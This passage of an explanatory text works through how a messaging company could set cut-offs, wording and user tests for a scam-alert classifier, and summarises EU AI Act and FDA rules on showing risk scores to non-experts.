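The user can carry on, delete the message, or check it by contacting the supposed sender at a number she finds herself. Checking takes little effort, so an alert can be useful even if it is usually wrong. The company can do nothing, put a quiet label beside the message, interrupt the user with an alert, or hold the message back until she asks for it.

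The company also chooses when to show the alert. Most people ignore the scams they receive, so an alert doesn't help them. In the example, the alert appears only when the user starts to reply or opens a link.

### A cut-off for each action

Suppose that a successful scam costs 50 and a needless alert costs 1, and that half of users heed alerts. If $p$ is the chance that the message is a scam, an alert saves $0.5 \times 50 \times p$ on average and costs $1 \times (1 - p)$. Alerting pays when

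$$25p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{26} \approx 3.8\%$$

If everyone heeded alerts, the cost rule for thresholds would set the cut-off at 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. If the alert appeared when the message arrived, and only one in ten recipients would have fallen for the scam, the average saving would drop to $2.5p$ and the cut-off would rise to 29%.

The costs are guesses, and better estimates are hard to find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that there is little systematic data on how common or serious AI-assisted scams are. If a scam costs 20 instead of 50, the cut-off is 9.1%, and if it costs 200, it is 1%. A company should calculate the cut-off across the range of costs it finds plausible.

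The other actions need cut-offs too. Suppose a quiet label is a tenth as annoying as an alert but stops only one scam in ten, and holding a message back stops nine in ten but counts as a harm of 10 if the message is genuine.

| Action | Cost if the message is genuine | Share of scams stopped | Best choice when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | below 2% |
| Quiet label | 0.1 | 10% | 2% to 4.3% |
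| Alert | 1 | 50% | 4.3% to 31% |
| Hold the message back | 10 | 90% | above 31% |

The alert now starts at 4.3% instead of 3.8%, because the label has a lower expected loss than the alert for doubtful messages. All these figures assume that $p$ is calibrated on messages like those the app's users receive.

### When the cut-off changes the behaviour

False alarms may teach people to ignore the alert. If only one user in five heeds it, an alert saves $10p$ on average, and it pays only when $p$ is above 1 / 11, or 9.1%. It may seem odd to warn less often when people listen less, but each alert still interrupts everyone and now prevents fewer scams. (If a needless alert cost something only to the people who heeded it, heeding would cancel out of the formula and the cut-off would stay at 2%.)

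The formula treats the rate at which users heed warnings as fixed, although that rate depends partly on the cut-off. Suppose users are about to act on 10,000 messages from strangers.

| Chance that the message is a scam | Messages | Scams | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% or more | 140 | 50 | 90 |
| 3.8% to 9.1% | 400 | 24 | 376 |
| Below 3.8% | 9,460 | 10 | 9,450 |

The net benefit of the alerts is the loss they prevent minus the cost of the needless ones.

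| Cut-off | Alerts | Net benefit if half of users heed | Net benefit if one in five heeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 540 | 1,384 | 274 |
| 9.1% | 140 | 1,160 | 410 |

If half of users heed alerts at either cut-off, the lower one is better. But if the 466 needless alerts at the lower cut-off cause only one in five users to heed alerts, the net benefit is 274 at the lower cut-off and 1,160 at the higher one. The 400 extra alerts directly reduce the net benefit by 136, and they reduce it by another 750 because fewer users heed the alerts about the 50 more obvious scams.

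A company that applied the formula without noticing that heeding changes with the cut-off could keep switching between two cut-offs. It would measure heeding at one half and set the cut-off at 3.8%, then see heeding fall and raise the cut-off to 9.1%. If heeding recovered, the company would return to 3.8%. To avoid this, it has to estimate heeding at each cut-off it is considering and compare the totals.

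Nobody can predict how much less often users will heed warnings, and the tornado surveys have conflicting results. Starting with a high cut-off and lowering it later is probably safer, because users who lose trust early may not fully regain it, as happened in the road-salting game.

### What to put on the screen

An alert can contain a label, a reason, a next step and a number. At the 3.8% cut-off, 74 of the 540 alerts are correct, or about 14 in 100, so a fair label is "Possible scam" rather than "Scam detected".

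A warning should give a reason the user can check. Users can check "This message asks you to pay your bank with gift cards", but with "unusual language pattern" they can only trust the classifier. The warning should also suggest a next step that is safe even when the alert is wrong, such as "Ring your bank on the number printed on your card."

The number could read "About 14 of every 100 messages with this alert are scams." Some users will think 14 is too few to worry about, so the company should explain that it alerts at that level because a check takes minutes and a scam can cost a great deal. Since that is a lot to read in the middle of a reply, the company could put the number and its explanation one tap away. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives similar advice to developers of software for doctors. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software*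 (2026) recommends putting the information that matters most to the decision first and making further detail available.

Advice developed for professionals may not suit the public. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, drew 12 reusable designs from 43 papers about AI tools for health professionals. They left out tools for patients because those serve very different aims. A company designing for non-experts therefore has to do more of its own testing.

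### Testing whether people understand it

The company can begin by asking a dozen or so people to say in their own words what the alert means. This will reveal most of the common misreadings but not how common they are, so a larger group should then answer fixed questions:

- Out of 100 messages with this alert, about how many are scams?
- If a message has no alert, what does that tell you?
- What would you do now?

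The question about the missing alert matters as much as the others, because the classifier misses some scams. People who answer these questions should not take part in the later test of behaviour, because the questions would make them more wary.

People's understanding, trust, liking and decision quality can change independently. Chrome's redesigned security warning changed what people did but hardly improved their understanding. People followed a trusted voice assistant no more often than a less trusted one. People also disliked the pauses that reduced their over-reliance.

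A company that chooses the alert its users like best may choose one that protects them poorly. Trust is especially easy to misread, because more trust is an improvement only if the classifier is reliable enough to justify it. The company should collect all four measures but choose between designs based on the decisions people make.

### Testing what people do

The main test should assign people at random to groups that receive the same messages and differ only in the alert. The scam app needs at least these groups:

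- no alert
- a label alone
- a label with a reason and a next step
- the same alert with the number on the front
- the same alert with the number one tap away

Participants use the app for several weeks, believing that the study is about messaging in general, and the company tells them the truth afterwards. Most messages are genuine, as in real life. The company plants harmless imitation scams that record whether someone opened the link. It attaches alerts to only some of these scams, to imitate the classifier's misses, and also to some genuine messages. Half of each group should get alerts at the rate that a 3.8% cut-off would produce and half at the rate for 9.1%. This shows how people's willingness to heed alerts changes with the number of false alarms, which the company needs to know to set the cut-off.

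The results for two possible designs might look like this. Alert A is a red screen with the word "Danger", and alert B gives a reason and a next step.

| Share of users who stopped | No alert | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam, classifier right | 10% | 60% | 56% |
| Genuine message, classifier wrong | 10% | 45% | 20% |
| Scam that the classifier missed | 10% | 6% | 10% |

Appropriate reliance takes at least two numbers to measure:

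$$\text{gain when right} = \text{share who stop at a scam with the alert} - \text{share who stop without it}$$

$$\text{harm when wrong} = \text{share who abandon a genuine message with the alert} - \text{share who abandon it without}$$

Alert A has a gain of 50 points and a harm of 35, while alert B has a gain of 46 and a harm of 10. The test needs a group without alerts, because otherwise the 10% who would have stopped anyway would be counted in the alert's gain. An average over all messages would hide the harm, as it did with the deepfake detector. The bottom row of the table, which measures omission errors, shows that users of alert A became slightly less careful when no alert appeared.

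The company can combine these figures by assigning a loss to each outcome. Suppose that an interruption causes a loss of 0.3 and abandoning a genuine message causes a loss of 2. A needless alert A then causes a loss of 0.3 + 0.35 × 2 = 1, the value assumed earlier, and a needless alert B causes a loss of 0.5. For the 10,000 messages, with the cut-off at 3.8%, the total loss is 3,780 without alerts, 2,416 with alert A and 2,311 with alert B. Alert B is the better design although it stops fewer of the scams that the classifier catches. Its best cut-off is also lower, about 2%, because its needless alerts do less harm. The company should therefore choose the wording and the cut-off together.

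The company needs about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 56%. It needs only about 50 per group to detect the difference between 45% and 20%. A small trial would therefore show that alert B is gentler, but not that it stops fewer scams.

### After release

People who know they are in a study may be more or less careful than usual, so the test can't replace a gradual release. Ji and Wang (2026), in *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, recommend that hospitals introduce AI systems that label pregnancies "high-risk" through monitored pilots, which track anxiety and fairness as well as medical results, and expand only afterwards. One method they suggest is the stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually gets the new system but at different times. The messaging company could release the alert region by region in the same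 way, using the regions still waiting as the comparison.

The company should then track the number of false alarms per user and the share of users who heed their first alert, their tenth and so on. If that share falls over successive alerts, it suggests that people are tiring of the alerts or losing faith in them. The company should decide in advance how to respond, for example by raising the cut-off if fewer than one user in three heeds the alert.

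It is harder to find out which messages were scams, because users who heed an alert often never learn. The company has to ask them later, work with banks that receive fraud reports, and have reviewers check a random sample of messages, with the users' consent. The sample must include messages without an alert so that the company can find the scams its classifier missed. Scammers will also change their wording to avoid the classifier, so its probabilities need regular recalibration.

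Once enough users have the alert, the company can estimate its effect by comparing how users respond to messages scored just above and just below the cut-off, as Albright did with Kentucky's bail scores.

### Show, advise or withhold

Designers disagree about how much of a classifier's output non-experts should see. Some would show the probability and let people judge. Others would recommend an action and show the probability only if the user taps for it. Still others would withhold the output from anyone who can't check it.

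The argument for showing the probability is that people lose different amounts from the same mistake. A shopkeeper who gets most of her orders from strangers may lose 5 from a needless alert instead of 1. Her cut-off is then 5 / 30, or about 17%, which she can't apply if she sees only an alert that appears at 3.8%. Players of the road-salting game did better with a probability than with advice alone, but they knew the exact costs and learned every night whether they had been right. App users know neither the exact costs nor whether they were right, and many people misread percentages.

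Readers can respond to a recommended action faster and with less effort than to a risk score, but the company then decides for everyone how bad each possible outcome would be. Making the score available with one tap would let readers judge for themselves, but few may tap, just as few users of chat assistants open the linked sources.

People who favour withholding scores argue that a reader who can't spot the classifier's errors will pass them on. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has raised a milder version of this argument, that AI functions for patients may need tighter controls than those for doctors because patients are less able to recognise mistakes. Several universities have gone further and withdrawn AI-text detectors from their teachers. The objection is that people still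 make judgments without the score. A teacher without a detector may still suspect students, and a user without an alert may lose her savings. A less restrictive option is to have a trained reviewer see the output first, as happens with OpenAI's notices to parents.

Ji and Wang describe a patient whose estimated risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, moves from "moderate" to "high" at 22 weeks. Her appointments become weekly, and she takes this as proof that something is wrong. Ji and Wang want staff to share the score with her, explain it, offer her a real choice and link the score to a clear plan. They acknowledge that there is almost no direct research on how such AI labels affect pregnant women, so their account of patients' anxiety relies on studies of ordinary screening.

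Much of the disagreement is about whether the reader can add anything to the classifier's estimate, which a test can answer. If the group with the number on the front makes better decisions both when the classifier is right and when it is wrong, the company should show it. If every design does more harm than good, the company should withhold the output or improve the classifier. The rest of the disagreement is about rights. Many people would say that a patient is entitled to an estimate about her own body even if she might misjudge it, but a teacher has no similar claim to a score about a student.

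| Approach | Situations that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Show the probability | The reader has time, bears the consequences and knows things that the classifier doesn't | A patient deciding whether to take a preventive drug |
| Recommend an action, with the number one tap away | The reader has seconds, and the same cheap step suits nearly everyone | A scam alert |
| Withhold, or send to a trained reviewer first | The reader can't check the output, and a mistake would hurt somebody else | A detector's verdict on a student's essay |

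### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category that has nothing to do with a risk score. It includes AI for education, employment and credit assessment, as well as many medical devices. Three of the Act's articles bear directly on how people read a classifier's output:

- Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and its known risks and help the organisation using it to interpret the output.
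- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard it. The article names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where the system helps to make decisions about people in areas such as education, the organisation must also inform those people.

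None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

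The list of high-risk uses includes systems that detect cheating during tests. An AI-text detector used on an exam would probably count, but it is less clear whether one used on a homework essay would. A scam alert in a messaging app is not on the list. The duty is to supply instructions to organisations, so it helps a teacher whose school has bought a detector more than a parent who uses an app at home.

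Organisations must already take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July amendment they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. These rules require companies to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to do so. People who are told that a score came from an AI system don't learn from this how often the score is wrong.

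### The American position on risk scores for patients

In the United States, medical software is exempt from regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions, including being meant for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers therefore counts as a device under the FDA's January 2026 guidance. Such software doesn't always need FDA approval, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

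How the FDA treats a risk score can depend on who sees it. If a program estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and shows the result to a doctor, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules. The agency was once stricter, and an older FDA chart listed risk scores among the outputs that made software a device. If the program shows the same estimate to the patient, the exemption doesn't apply, and the developer has to look to the FDA's other policies. The FDA also still regulates programs for doctors that predict a heart problem within the next 24 hours. It reasons that automation bias grows when people must act urgently, because they have no time to consider other information.

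The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't tell developers whether to give patients a percentage, a count or a label. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for views on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI. The discussion paper is not new policy, as MedTech Dive notes, and comments closed on 19 October. Patients, doctors and companies had sent in hundreds of them, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*
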